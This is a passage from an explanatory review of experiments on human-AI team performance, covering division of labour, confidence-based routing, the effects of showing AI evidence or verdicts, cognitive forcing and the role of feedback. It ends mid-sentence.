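In *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021) asked whether groups gain more on harder versions of the same task. Participants worked first alone and later in teams to assign students to dorm rooms, trying to satisfy the students' preferences within a list of constraints. Team members could chat and move different students at the same time, according to *Empirica*, which describes the software for the experiment.

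The University of Pennsylvania's *Can we predict whether a team of interacting individuals will outperform ...* reports that teams were more efficient than even the most efficient individual on complex tasks, but not on simple ones. It defines complexity by the number of parts in a task and how much those parts depend on each other. A simple task has little work to divide, so the time spent coordinating is mostly wasted.

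Efficiency depends on both time and the quality of the room plan, so a team could win by working faster rather than by finding a better plan. A person working with an AI is unlikely to gain that speed advantage, because the person will seldom make the AI faster. But a complex task does give the pair more parts to divide.

Together, these experiments suggest that a pair can expect to gain when either member can show the other which answer is right, or when each does the part of the work it is better at.

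### The arithmetic of dividing a task

Suppose a tax adviser and an AI can each answer clients' questions. An answer is right only if it uses the right facts about the client and applies the right rules. The adviser gets the facts right 90% of the time and the rules 60% of the time. The AI gets the facts right 70% of the time and the rules 95% of the time. If errors in the two parts are independent, the adviser alone is right in 54% of cases (0.90 × 0.60) and the AI alone in 66.5% (0.70 × 0.95). If the adviser establishes the facts and the AI applies the rules, they are right in 85.5% of cases (0.90 × 0.95).

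This is a synergy of 19 points, and nobody had to choose between two finished answers. The pair only needs to know who is usually better at each part, which is much easier to find out than who is right about a particular case.

Some of the gain disappears when the parts are put together. The adviser may leave out a fact that seemed unimportant to her, or the AI may misread her notes. If one handover in ten fails and makes the answer wrong, accuracy falls from 85.5% to 77%. The divided pair still beats the AI alone, at 66.5%, as long as more than 78% of handovers succeed (66.5/85.5 = 0.78).

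The adviser must also do her part better than the AI would, not just better than she does the other part. A good division of labour can therefore become a bad one when the model changes. If a new model gets the facts right 92% of the time and is no better than the old one with the rules, it will score 87.4% alone, and dividing the work would lower accuracy even with perfect handovers.

Dividing a problem can also make an answer easier to check. Stafford's *The wisdom of deliberative crowds* describes an experiment in which some groups learned to break a numerical estimate into smaller ones and calculate the result. To work out the number of schools in a city, for example, they might estimate its population, the share who are children and the size of a typical school. These groups made smaller errors than groups told to share their initial estimates (*d* = 0.26, a small to medium effect).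 Individuals asked to use the method alone did not get the same benefit. The gain may therefore have come from discussing the smaller estimates, which people can question more easily than a single total.

### Who puts the parts together

Someone has to combine the parts of divided work and notice when they don't fit. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026), one scientist set the goals for a series of X-ray measurements on materials made of nanoparticles. A lead AI agent turned the goals into tasks, and other agents ran the instrument, analysed the data and chose where to measure next. The agents used established scientific software for the calculations. The work took more than 50 hours over three sessions.

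Luthra and colleagues kept every message and used language models to trace who had contributed to each decision, with people checking samples. Between 59% and 68% of error corrections involved more than one participant, and about half of all decisions used another participant's input, so the specialists contributed to each other's work. But most participants were AI agents, so these figures don't show how much the scientist added. Nobody tested the scientist or the agents alone.

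*AI Agents for Inventory Control* shows how much performance can depend on which partner makes the final decision. Before testing people, the researchers combined a language model with a standard formula for ordering stock on 1,320 simulated ordering problems. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the formula alone scored 0.445 and the model alone 0.494. When the model forecast demand and the formula calculated the order, the score was 0.501, barely better than the model alone. When the model received the formula's recommendation and then chose the order, the score was 0.538.

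A likely reason is that the formula can't detect unusual events. If a shipment never arrives, the formula keeps counting it as stock on the way and orders too little, while a model with the final say can correct this. But a shop should also keep more stock when running out costs a lot compared with storage. The formula makes this adjustment well, and letting the model overrule it weakened the adjustment. From the lowest to the highest cost ratio, the share of periods with leftover stock rose by 12.7 percentage points under the formula alone, but by only 6.9 points when the model could overrule it.

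### What people added to the inventory decisions

The same researchers then asked 69 participants in a classroom to order stock for three products, each under a different arrangement. The table gives the average scores.

| Who decided | Score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person, with the formula's advice | 0.466 |
| Language model, with the formula's advice | 0.482 |
| Language model, with the formula's advice and a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
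| Person, with advice from both the formula and the language model | 0.534 |

The 10% gain mentioned earlier is over a baseline of 0.484. This baseline is not in the table because the researchers chose the better of the person and the model separately for each product. The experiment shows synergy between a person and a language model when both use the formula, but it included no unaided people. Unaided people would change the conclusion only if they scored above 0.484, which seems unlikely because people who had the formula's advice averaged 0.466.

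The best arrangement did not divide the work between people and the model. People ordered more when the model had failed to account for missing shipments, and they ordered fewer blazers in summer. The model was also supposed to adjust for such things, and often did. The pair gained because the person and the model missed different things. When the researchers divided the work so that the person gave strategic guidance and the model placed the orders, the pair did no better than the model without guidance.

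An average gain like this could arise even if no individual did better than both the model alone and their own unaided work. If weak participants copied the model and strong ones ignored it, the group's average would still exceed both the model's score and the average of people without it. When the researchers compared each person with the better of that person's two alternatives, the average gain was clearly positive for one product (0.048) and indistinguishable from zero for the other two (-0.012 and 0.022).

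The researchers also estimate that at least 30% to 60% of people, depending on the product, did better than either they or the model would have done alone. That estimate is less convincing because the model's results vary from run to run, and the researchers used its average as the benchmark. Someone who copied the model exactly would beat that average about half the time by luck.

### Simulated teams with assigned approvals

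Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026), in *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, tried to reduce the losses from combining contributions. They ran 1,482 simulated sessions on 38 archaeology problems, such as finding the century in which copper use first peaked. An AI agent worked alone, with a "data analyst", with a "researcher", or with both.

The same language model, DeepSeek V3.2, played every member, so no people took part. Only the members' instructions differed. The data analyst's emphasised choosing variables and checking numbers, while the researcher's emphasised reading the question precisely.

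In some sessions, the team began by writing down who knew what, who was responsible for what, and what evidence the answer needed. It also decided which actions needed approval, and from whom. One agent alone scored 0.71, and the teams scored as follows:

| Team | No added structure | Shared record and approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and data analyst | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Agent and researcher | 0.68 | 0.73 |
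| Agent and both | 0.63 | 0.76 |

Without structure, adding members made the result worse. In one session on the copper question, the data analyst asked for more evidence, but the agent didn't have to wait for it and submitted the 9th century BCE. The correct answer was the 35th century BCE. In a session with approvals, the answer was checked before it was submitted.

The added structure raised the three-member team's score by 0.13. The shared record alone raised it to 0.69, and approvals that the researchers assigned in advance raised it to 0.64, so the two seem to work best together. But the structured team scored only 0.05 higher than a single agent, with a standard error of about 0.05 on each score. It still scored lower than the single agent on a separate measure of how well the evidence supported the answer (0.23 against 0.28).

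These simulations are better evidence about coordination than about synergy between people and AI. Every member had the abilities of the same model, so extra members brought no new knowledge, as real experts would. Real experts might also approve actions without reading them. The structured three-member team sent 18 messages per session, compared with six without structure, so some of its gain may have come from extra thinking that a single agent could also have done. There is not yet evidence from real teams that written responsibilities and required approvals help as much as they did in these simulations.

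### Why creating might gain where choosing loses

In the 2024 meta-analysis, pairs did worse than the better of the two alone on decision tasks and may have done slightly better on creation tasks. Demonstrability and division of labour may explain the difference. When a doctor chooses between her diagnosis and an AI's, she has to give up one of them, so any gain depends on knowing which to believe. When she writes a letter to a patient with an AI, she can keep most of the AI's draft, correct a wrong dose and add something the patient told her. She can judge one part at a time and use the AI's work without discarding her own.

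The evidence for this explanation is thin. The gain on creation tasks could be chance, and the 2026 update still found an overall loss for generative AI, though people also use generative AI to help them choose. If the AI of 2020 to 2023 was worse at writing than at classifying, people would have been the stronger partner more often on creation tasks, and that alone would favour synergy. A better test would randomly assign people to write an answer or choose one from a list, with the same problems and the same AI.

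*The Cybernetic Teammate* comes closer to such a test because its participants both created ideas and chose among them. In this 2024 field experiment, 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble developed new products for their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned the participants to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each person or pair wrote five ideas, chose one and developed it into a proposal. Experts then rated the proposals without knowing who had used AI.

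AI improved the ideas but not the choice among them. Pairs of people without AI picked their own best idea about 50% of the time, compared with roughly 37% for participants with AI and 20% for picking at random. The ideas chosen with AI were still better on average, because all five tended to be better. This fits the view that AI helps more with creating than with choosing, but participants may not have asked the AI to help them choose.

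### What an experiment without an AI-only condition can show

Final proposals from pairs of people without AI were 0.24 standard deviations better in quality than those from individuals without AI. The gain over the same baseline was 0.37 for individuals with AI and 0.39 for pairs with AI. The gain for individuals with AI is clear augmentation, but the experiment can't measure synergy between people and AI because the AI didn't work alone in any of the four conditions.

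Testing GPT-4 alone could have changed the conclusion. Many participants kept more than three quarters of the AI's sentences almost word for word, so GPT-4 might have scored about as well from the written brief alone. Its proposals might also have been much worse without the participants' knowledge of their products. The researchers could easily have checked by giving GPT-4 the same business problems and sending its proposals to the same experts.

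The experiment doesn't show synergy between the two people in a pair either, because it compares the pair with an average individual. If individual scores follow a bell curve, the better of two separate proposals will score 0.56 standard deviations above the average, more than double the 0.24 that pairs without AI achieved. Some of the 0.56 reflects luck in the ratings, and a company would have to identify the better proposal to benefit from it. Even so, the company might have done better by having the two people work separately.

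The paper attributes another result to a "unique synergy" between teamwork and AI. Among individuals without AI, 5.8% produced a proposal in the top tenth, and the rate for pairs of people with AI was 9.2 percentage points higher. The pairs' advantage over individuals with AI could be due to chance (*p* = 0.061), and again there is no comparison with the AI alone.

The experiment is more informative about dividing work between specialists. Each pair had one member from research and one from the commercial side. Without AI, individuals from research proposed more technical ideas and commercial staff more market-oriented ones. With AI, this difference disappeared. An AI that covers both fields may therefore reduce handovers between them at a company. But the AI-assisted proposals resembled each other more, which could leave the company with fewer distinct ideas to choose from.

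### Deciding how to share the work

A team that has a set of past cases with known answers can choose an arrangement in four steps:

1. **Score each part separately.** Split the work into parts where possible, and measure the person and the AI on each. Overall scores can hide a part that the weaker one does better.
2. **Look for a reason to combine them.** If one does better on every part and already has all the information the other has, let that one do the whole task, unless the two make different mistakes and can recognise them.
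3. **Divide the work if each is better at some part.** Decide who combines the parts and what each must pass on. Then try some handovers and count the failures. In the tax example, the division stopped paying once more than 22% of handovers failed.
4. **Test joint work if the task won't divide.** Take cases on which the person and the AI disagree, show the person the AI's reasoning, and record her final answers. Joint work is worth trying only if these are right more often than the answers of whichever source does better on the same cases. Otherwise, let the better source decide, unless something visible in advance shows which cases to give to the other.

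## Choosing who decides each case and what the person sees

The usual signal for dividing up cases is the AI's own confidence. A hospital could let an AI report the scans it is most confident about and send the rest to a radiologist. The hospital would still have to decide whether the radiologist sees the scan alone, the scan with suspicious areas marked, or the AI's verdict as well. Choosing who decides a case is *routing*, and choosing what the person sees is *assistance*. Each affects the other. If radiologists get only the scans the AI is less confident about, its verdicts on those scans will be wrong more often than usual, so showing the verdicts may do more harm than it would on ordinary scans.

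### Routing by confidence

The simplest routing rule is a threshold. The AI answers every case and gives a confidence, and a person decides the cases where that confidence is below the threshold. Compared with using the AI alone, accuracy changes by

gain = share of cases sent to people × (human accuracy on them - AI accuracy on them)

People can therefore add something even if the AI is better overall, provided they are better on the cases below the threshold.

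Confidence is *calibrated* if it matches accuracy on average, so that 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. It *discriminates* if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Deciding which cases to send to a person depends mainly on discrimination. Suppose an AI gets 80 of 100 cases right. If its confidence is 80% every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its 20 errors from the rest. If its confidence is 99% when it is right and 95% when it is wrong, it is badly overconfident, but sending every case below 97% to a person catches exactly the 20 errors.

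Developers can improve calibration by rescaling an AI's confidence scores. If the rescaling keeps the scores in the same order, the lowest-scoring cases stay the same, so it doesn't help pick out the AI's errors with a threshold. Calibration still matters if a rule compares the AI's confidence with the person's, or if a person reads the score. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) points out that poor calibration leads people to misinterpret the score.

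A common measure of discrimination is the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means confidence carries no information, and 1 means it separates right from wrong perfectly. In the *Beyond Accuracy* experiment, 110 people judged which of four colours had the most dots in a three-second animation. They answered, saw an AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their answer. Each person worked with one of five AIs.

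| AI's accuracy | AI's AUC | People before advice | People after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

When the AI's confidence didn't indicate whether it was right, people ended up about as accurate as the AI. They beat it by 12 points when its confidence almost perfectly separated its right answers from its wrong ones. The AI that was right only 55% of the time helped people more than three of the four AIs that were right 66% of the time.

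These participants learned the right answer after each of 100 trials, so they could find out how far to trust the AI's confidence. Current language models also discriminate much less well than the best AIs in the table. On the oversight questions described earlier, Shi and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini. In the dots experiment, people whose AI had an AUC of 0.76 scored only three points higher than the AI.

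### Why no fixed rule is safe

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that a team with no record of past cases cannot safely rely on any rule such as following whoever is more confident, even if the human and the AI are both perfectly calibrated.

The theorem covers questions with two possible answers, where the goal is to get as many right as possible. Each party gives a calibrated probability, and a fixed rule turns the two probabilities into one answer. The rule uses only those probabilities and doesn't involve chance. Peng and colleagues call a rule *reliable* if it never does worse than the less accurate party, whatever the cases are like, which is a much weaker requirement than synergy. They show that every reliable rule follows the same party every time, except in ties and cases where the other party is completely certain. Any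 rule that switches between the two for other reasons will do worse than both of them in some settings.

For example, at each of two clinics, a doctor and an AI estimate the probability that each of 100 patients has a disease, and their estimates are always 90% or 40%.

| Doctor | AI | Patients | Ill at the north clinic | Ill at the south clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 45 | 45 | 40 |
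| 90% | 40% | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 40% | 90% | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 40% | 40% | 45 | 20 | 15 |

The doctor is calibrated at both clinics. She gives 50 patients a probability of 90%, and 45 of them are ill. She gives the other 50 a probability of 40%, and 20 of them are ill. If she diagnoses illness whenever her estimate is above 50%, she is right about 45 + 30 = 75 patients. The same is true of the AI.

Suppose the clinics follow whoever is more confident. When the doctor and the AI disagree, one is 90% sure of illness and the other 60% sure of health, so they diagnose illness. At the south clinic this is right for all ten disputed patients, and the pair gets 80 right. At the north clinic it is wrong for all ten, and the pair gets 70 right, fewer than either would alone. Averaging the two estimates gives a 65% chance of illness, which leads to the same diagnoses. If the clinics instead diagnose health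 in every disagreement, the pair gets 80 right in the north and 70 in the south. Since the doctor and the AI give the same estimates at both clinics, the clinics can't tell from the estimates which rule to use.

Calibration describes each party on its own. At the north clinic, the doctor's 90% predictions are right for 90% of patients overall, but they are always right when the AI agrees and always wrong when it doesn't. In their proof, Peng and colleagues construct a setting like this for every rule that switches between the parties.

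The theorem rules out a guarantee, so a rule may still work well on most tasks. Dropping one of its assumptions can also bring a guarantee back:

- **Certainty.** A calibrated party that gives a probability of 0% or 100% is never wrong, so following it is always safe. One party could therefore make the decisions while the other overrides only obvious errors. A probability of 95% isn't enough, and real people and AIs are sometimes wrong when they feel or appear certain.
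- **Independence.** If several jurors vote independently and each is right more than half the time, a majority vote beats any one of them. Nobody can guarantee that a human and an AI make independent errors.
- **Another measure of success.** If the pair gives a probability and the score is its squared error, the average of the two estimates is never worse than the less accurate party's. Peng and colleagues leave open what happens when a question has more than two answers.
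- **More information.** A doctor who reads why the AI's estimate is 40% has more to go on than the two numbers. So does a clinic with records of past disagreements and how they turned out.

*Learning to defer* uses such records to train an algorithm. From past cases with the human's answer, the AI's answer and the correct answer, the algorithm learns to predict whether to use the human or the AI on a new case. Unlike a threshold on the AI's confidence, it can leave a case with an unsure AI if people tend to do even worse on similar cases. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) credits Madras and colleagues (2018) with framing deferral as a way to improve the joint accuracy of humans and AI. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag developed training methods that approach the best possible rule as the number of past cases grows.

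### Sending 280 of 1,918 sentences to people

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Google DeepMind researchers tested routing on 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, Google's chatbot, had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate.

The AI in the experiment was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to check facts. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the most common verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of valid runs that gave that verdict.

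The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences. Without AI help, 475 online workers checked the same sentences, with about five or six rating each one. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority vote was right on 80.6% of sentences. An appendix gives the majority vote's accuracy as 84.7%, which is also below the AI's.

The researchers then used the human vote for the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. The table's figures for the other 1,638 sentences are calculated from the published figures.

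| | 280 least confident | Other 1,638 | All 1,918 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 60.5% | about 92% | 87.7% |
| Human majority | 71.3% | about 82% | 80.6% |

Routing worked because the AI's accuracy was about 32 points lower on the sentences it was unsure about, while people's was only 11 points lower. These 280 sentences are 14.6% of the total, and people were 10.8 points more accurate than the AI on them, so the gain is 0.146 × 10.8 = 1.6 points. This accounts for the significant improvement from 87.7% for the AI alone to the published 89.3%.

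Routing also saved a lot of work. At the average speed of 25 ratings an hour, collecting 5.5 ratings for every sentence takes about 420 hours, while doing so for only the 280 takes about 60. The 280 may take somewhat longer, since they are probably harder than average.

The threshold limits how much people can contribute. The AI made about 236 errors, and about 125 of them were in the 1,638 sentences that nobody checked. Even if people had made no mistakes on the other 280 sentences, overall accuracy would have reached only 93.5%. The researchers also chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain probably looks slightly larger than it is. Other thresholds below 74% also gave higher accuracy than the AI alone, so the improvement doesn't depend on one particular value.

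### Evidence without a verdict

The AI was wrong about nearly 40% of the 280 sentences, so it was unclear whether its output could help people check them. The researchers compared nine forms of assistance with no assistance, using a different group of about 72 people for each. The table shows individual accuracy with no assistance and with two of the nine forms, split by whether the AI's verdict was right. The last figure in each row is calculated from the other two.

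| What people saw | All 280 | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Search results with quotations were the only form of assistance that significantly raised overall accuracy. They helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, perhaps because a good quotation is still useful when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped people more when the AI was right but misled many of them when it was wrong.

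Two other forms, search results without selected quotations and a debate, made no significant difference whether the AI was right or wrong. In the debate, people saw one AI argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. The researchers suspect that people may have ignored both forms.

A bonus for accuracy did not stop people from following the AI's wrong verdicts. In a further test, participants could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse than unaided people when the AI was wrong.

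The figures in the table also suggest when a verdict is worth showing. If the AI is right about a share *q* of some set of cases, the expected scores are:

- AI alone: 100*q*
- people with evidence: 79.3*q* + 64(1 - *q*)
- people with evidence, reasoning and verdict: 86*q* + 45(1 - *q*)

People shown evidence do best when the AI is right less than about 74% of the time, and the AI alone does best when it is right at least about 76% of the time. Showing people the AI's verdict would be best only between those figures. These percentages come from hard sentences and would probably differ for easier ones. The researchers later tried dividing cases by the AI's confidence. People saw evidence when confidence was low and verdicts when it was in the middle, and the AI decided the most confident cases alone. This did no better than using one form of assistance throughout.

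All forms of assistance slowed the fact-checkers, and search results slowed them most. Evidence can save time on other tasks. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked whether court cases met the requirements for a ruling against someone who had not responded to a lawsuit. An assistant that gave citations raised their accuracy by 5.3 points and cut their time per requirement by more than a quarter. The assistant probably saved time because the reviewers had to search the case documents anyway, while the fact-checkers had extra web pages to read. The reported results don't include the AI's own accuracy, so they don't show whether reviewers with the assistant did better than the AI alone.

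### When practice replaced the evidence

The DeepMind researchers repeated the evidence condition with 264 people to get enough ratings for a majority vote. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, 24 points above the AI. The same arithmetic gives a gain of 0.146 × 24 = 3.5 points and a total of 91.2%, which matches the published 91.3% apart from rounding.

Some of the gain from 89.3% to 91.3% may come from practice rather than the evidence. The unaided votes came from the start of the project, while the evidence experiment was open to people who had taken part before.

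A third wave of experiments used the same pool of workers, who by then had more experience with fact-checking. Individuals working without help judged 74.1% of the 280 sentences correctly, up from 67.3% in the previous wave. Showing people search results and quotations no longer improved their accuracy significantly. People who saw everything, including the AI's verdict and its confidence, scored 70.0%, significantly worse than those with no help.

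Routing still helped when the 280 sentences went to practised people without assistance. Overall accuracy was 90.3% by majority vote, 2.6 points above the AI alone, and 89.7% with only one person's rating per sentence. Majority-vote accuracy was 90.5% when people saw the evidence and 88.9% when they saw the full output. Evidence therefore added only 0.2 points once both groups had practised, and most of the pair's advantage came from giving the right sentences to skilled people.

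A team that tests its AI assistance only on newcomers could keep using an interface that later makes its staff's decisions worse. A much better AI would also change which cases people should see and what information they should see with each case.

### Asking for the person's judgment first

An AI's verdict can also mislead professionals. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The suggestions were right for the first ten images, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 80% to 20%.

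One response is to have people record their own answer before they see the AI's. This is a form of *cognitive forcing*, which means designing an interface to make people stop and think instead of automatically accepting the AI's answer. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" serve the same purpose, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

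In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forcing designs with 199 people. The designs were meant to make people engage with the AI's explanations instead of habitually accepting or rejecting its suggestions. Forcing significantly reduced overreliance compared with simply showing explanations, but there was a trade-off between how well people did with a system and how much they liked and trusted it. People who enjoy demanding thinking benefited most.

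Later tests of forcing have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that forcing made people more biased towards the AI in some studies.

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested a milder version, in which people saw only part of the explanation for the AI's suggestion and had to work out the rest. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations worked better. Full explanations may work well here because people can check them easily. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which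 explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task.

Sparse evidence from medical work suggests that it matters when people see the AI's answer. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five specialists made a diagnosis before they saw the AI's, while three other specialists and three trainee doctors used the AI as they worked. Accuracy rose by similar amounts in both groups, but the doctors who judged first agreed with the AI more in the end. If having to judge first protected their independence, they would more likely have agreed with it less. But the study had few doctors, and trainees in only one group, so the order may not have caused the difference.

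*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) found a clearer advantage for judging before seeing the AI's output. Specialists marked brief awakenings in sleep recordings, with AI help either from the start or as a check on their finished work. Their counts improved more when the AI help came afterwards, although many of them preferred it from the start.

Even if judging first doesn't improve a person's decisions, it leaves a record of what she thought before seeing the AI's answer. A team can then count how many errors she corrected after seeing it and how many right answers she abandoned. The team can't count these if the interface shows the AI's answer immediately.

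### Several candidate answers

An AI can also offer several possible answers and leave the choice to the person. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people the two most likely answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, each with a short explanation, on questions where the model was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, compared with 37.7% for the model alone. Most of the gain came from questions the model got right, where people's accuracy rose by 17.4 points. Where the model was wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. People mainly learned answers the AI already had right, which adds little to using the AI directly.

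The human and the AI can also build the list together. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) presents a two-threshold method for this, and its lists outperformed those of the human or the AI alone. Such a list would help a doctor decide which diseases to test for, but if she has to name one disease, she still has to choose from the list.

### Combining judgments with a formula

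A team can collect the human's and the AI's answers separately and combine them with a statistical formula, so the AI can't persuade the person to abandon a right answer. This worked well for Steyvers and colleagues' distorted pictures, where the human's and the AI's confidence both helped indicate whether their answers were right, and the researchers had plenty of pictures with known answers. On the oversight questions, Shi and colleagues' formula for combining human and AI confidence did not consistently beat using the answer of whichever was more confident.

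Without confidence ratings or details of the case, a fixed formula for settling yes-or-no disagreements between a human and an AI can only follow the same party every time or give the same answer to every disputed case. Answering yes to every disputed case can make sense in medical screening, where missing a disease is worse than a false alarm, but it won't always maximise accuracy.

Any of these arrangements can fail without anyone noticing, so a team needs to know what to look for in its records. The table lists how long each arrangement takes and the clearest sign that it isn't working.

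| Arrangement | Time it takes | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Routing by confidence | People work only on the cases they receive | They do no better than the AI on those cases, or a random check of the AI's other cases finds many errors |
| Evidence without a verdict | More if people must read new material, less if it points them to the right place in a file | People do no better than unaided, even when the AI is right |
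| Evidence with a verdict | More than no help in the fact-checking study | People do worse than unaided when the AI is wrong |
| Judging first | A full human judgment on every case, plus time to reconsider | People's first answers get worse over time because they expect the AI to correct them |
| Several candidate answers | Time to read and compare each candidate | People pick a wrong candidate when a right one is on the list |
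| Combining by formula | A human judgment on every case, and past cases with known answers | On new cases, the formula does worse than the better single source |

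## Practice and feedback

People who start working with an AI have to learn when it is reliable, and most experiments end before they can. Some researchers think this partly explains why human-AI pairs have often done poorly in those experiments.

### What most experiments left out

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) recorded how much opportunity each of the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis gave participants to learn. The typical study had one session, a median of 30 cases, no practice round and no *outcome feedback*, which means telling participants the right answer after they have decided. Only ten papers included outcome feedback.

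The table compares synergy, measured in Hedges' g, with and without feedback. The brackets show 95% credible intervals, which contain the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model is right.

| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | -0.17 (-0.37 to 0.00), 272 effects | +0.12 (-0.28 to 0.34), 98 effects |
| Experiments in which the AI explained its answers | -0.31 (-0.48 to -0.11), 148 effects | +0.30 (-0.18 to 0.48), 24 effects |

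Both intervals for feedback include zero, so the data don't establish that pairs with feedback have synergy. The evidence that feedback matters is stronger for experiments with explanations, where the estimated gain is 0.60 (0 to 0.94). Berger and colleagues found no sign that feedback mattered in experiments without explanations. They suggest that explanations help mainly when people can check them against results and so learn when the AI is reliable.

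The 24 effects behind that idea come from only four papers, according to the list in the supplement to Berger and colleagues. None of the 74 papers randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not, so experiments with feedback may have had more synergy for other reasons. Berger and colleagues adjusted for 12 other features of the experiments, one at a time, and feedback still pointed towards more synergy, but a combination of features, or one that nobody recorded, could be responsible.

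Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalysed the data behind one of the four papers, in which people judged the sentiment of reviews or answered logic questions. Pairs did better on average than the better of the two alone, but they gained only 21% to 38% of what an oracle would have gained. For the logic questions, the analysis did not establish that this advantage would extend to other questions of the same type. The gain came almost entirely from following the AI when it was right, and on every question the AI got wrong, people with the AI did worse than people without it. So even the positive results with feedback and explanations don't show that people had learned to spot the AI's errors.

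The estimates may also be too low, because most of the ten papers reported only average performance over all cases, including the first ones, before participants had learned anything. Berger and colleagues found case-by-case data for three studies. In these, people increasingly followed an AI that outperformed them, but only if they had some informative signal.

In its press release *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development calls the earlier verdict on human–AI teams "overly pessimistic". That may be true, but showing it would require experiments that vary feedback.

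### Experiments that varied feedback

At least two teams have run such experiments and published them, one in 2024 and the other in 2026. Neither tested for synergy, but their results show how feedback affects people's use of an AI.

In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2024), Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues asked 1,511 people to predict whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. Participants first gave a probability on their own, then revised it after seeing the AI's. Some learned the outcome after each couple and some didn't, and some also saw which facts had influenced the AI.

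Feedback increased the weight people gave the AI by about 0.3 standard deviations in both of the study's experiments. It reduced their errors by about 0.16 standard deviations in one experiment and by a statistically insignificant 0.05 in the other. Explanations didn't make feedback more useful, contrary to the pattern in the pooled data. But only ten couples counted towards each person's score, which may be too few to learn how to use an explanation.

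Accuracy improved less than trust partly because feedback made people overreact. For example, someone might first answer 40%, see the AI's prediction of 70%, and change her answer to 80%. People overshot the AI's prediction like this in 8% of cases without feedback and 21% with it. They also moved away from the AI's prediction more often, in 7% of cases rather than 3%. They often moved away after following the AI on an earlier couple and finding that their own first guess had been better.

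In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn to distrust a bad assistant. In their third experiment, 420 students answered 30 questions about topics such as physics and probability, then got advice from a language model on five of them. About half discussed these five questions with the model. On the first four, it always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong one with others. On the fifth, it always argued against the correct answer the student had been most confident in. The table shows how often students in these discussions gave up that answer.

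| Assistant's record on the first four questions | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, students didn't clearly distinguish between the two assistants, since the difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. With feedback, they did, which protected them from the assistant with the bad record but made them more likely to accept a wrong answer from the one with the good record. Accepting it may have been reasonable, because students also learned from the feedback to doubt themselves. The researchers had chosen the first four questions so that each student had been confidently wrong about two of them. But students couldn't learn from four questions to predict when a usually reliable assistant would be wrong.

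### How many cases it takes to learn when to trust an AI

For a person and an AI to do better together than either does alone, the person has to learn which kinds of cases the AI judges better than she does. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of cases. She is right 70% of the time on both, while the AI is right 80% of the time on the first and 60% on the second, so each alone scores 70% overall. If she follows the AI on the first kind and her own judgment on the second, she scores 75%. Knowing only the AI's overall accuracy would not improve her score.

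To find this out, she has to see the AI's answers graded. The number of graded cases she needs of each kind is roughly

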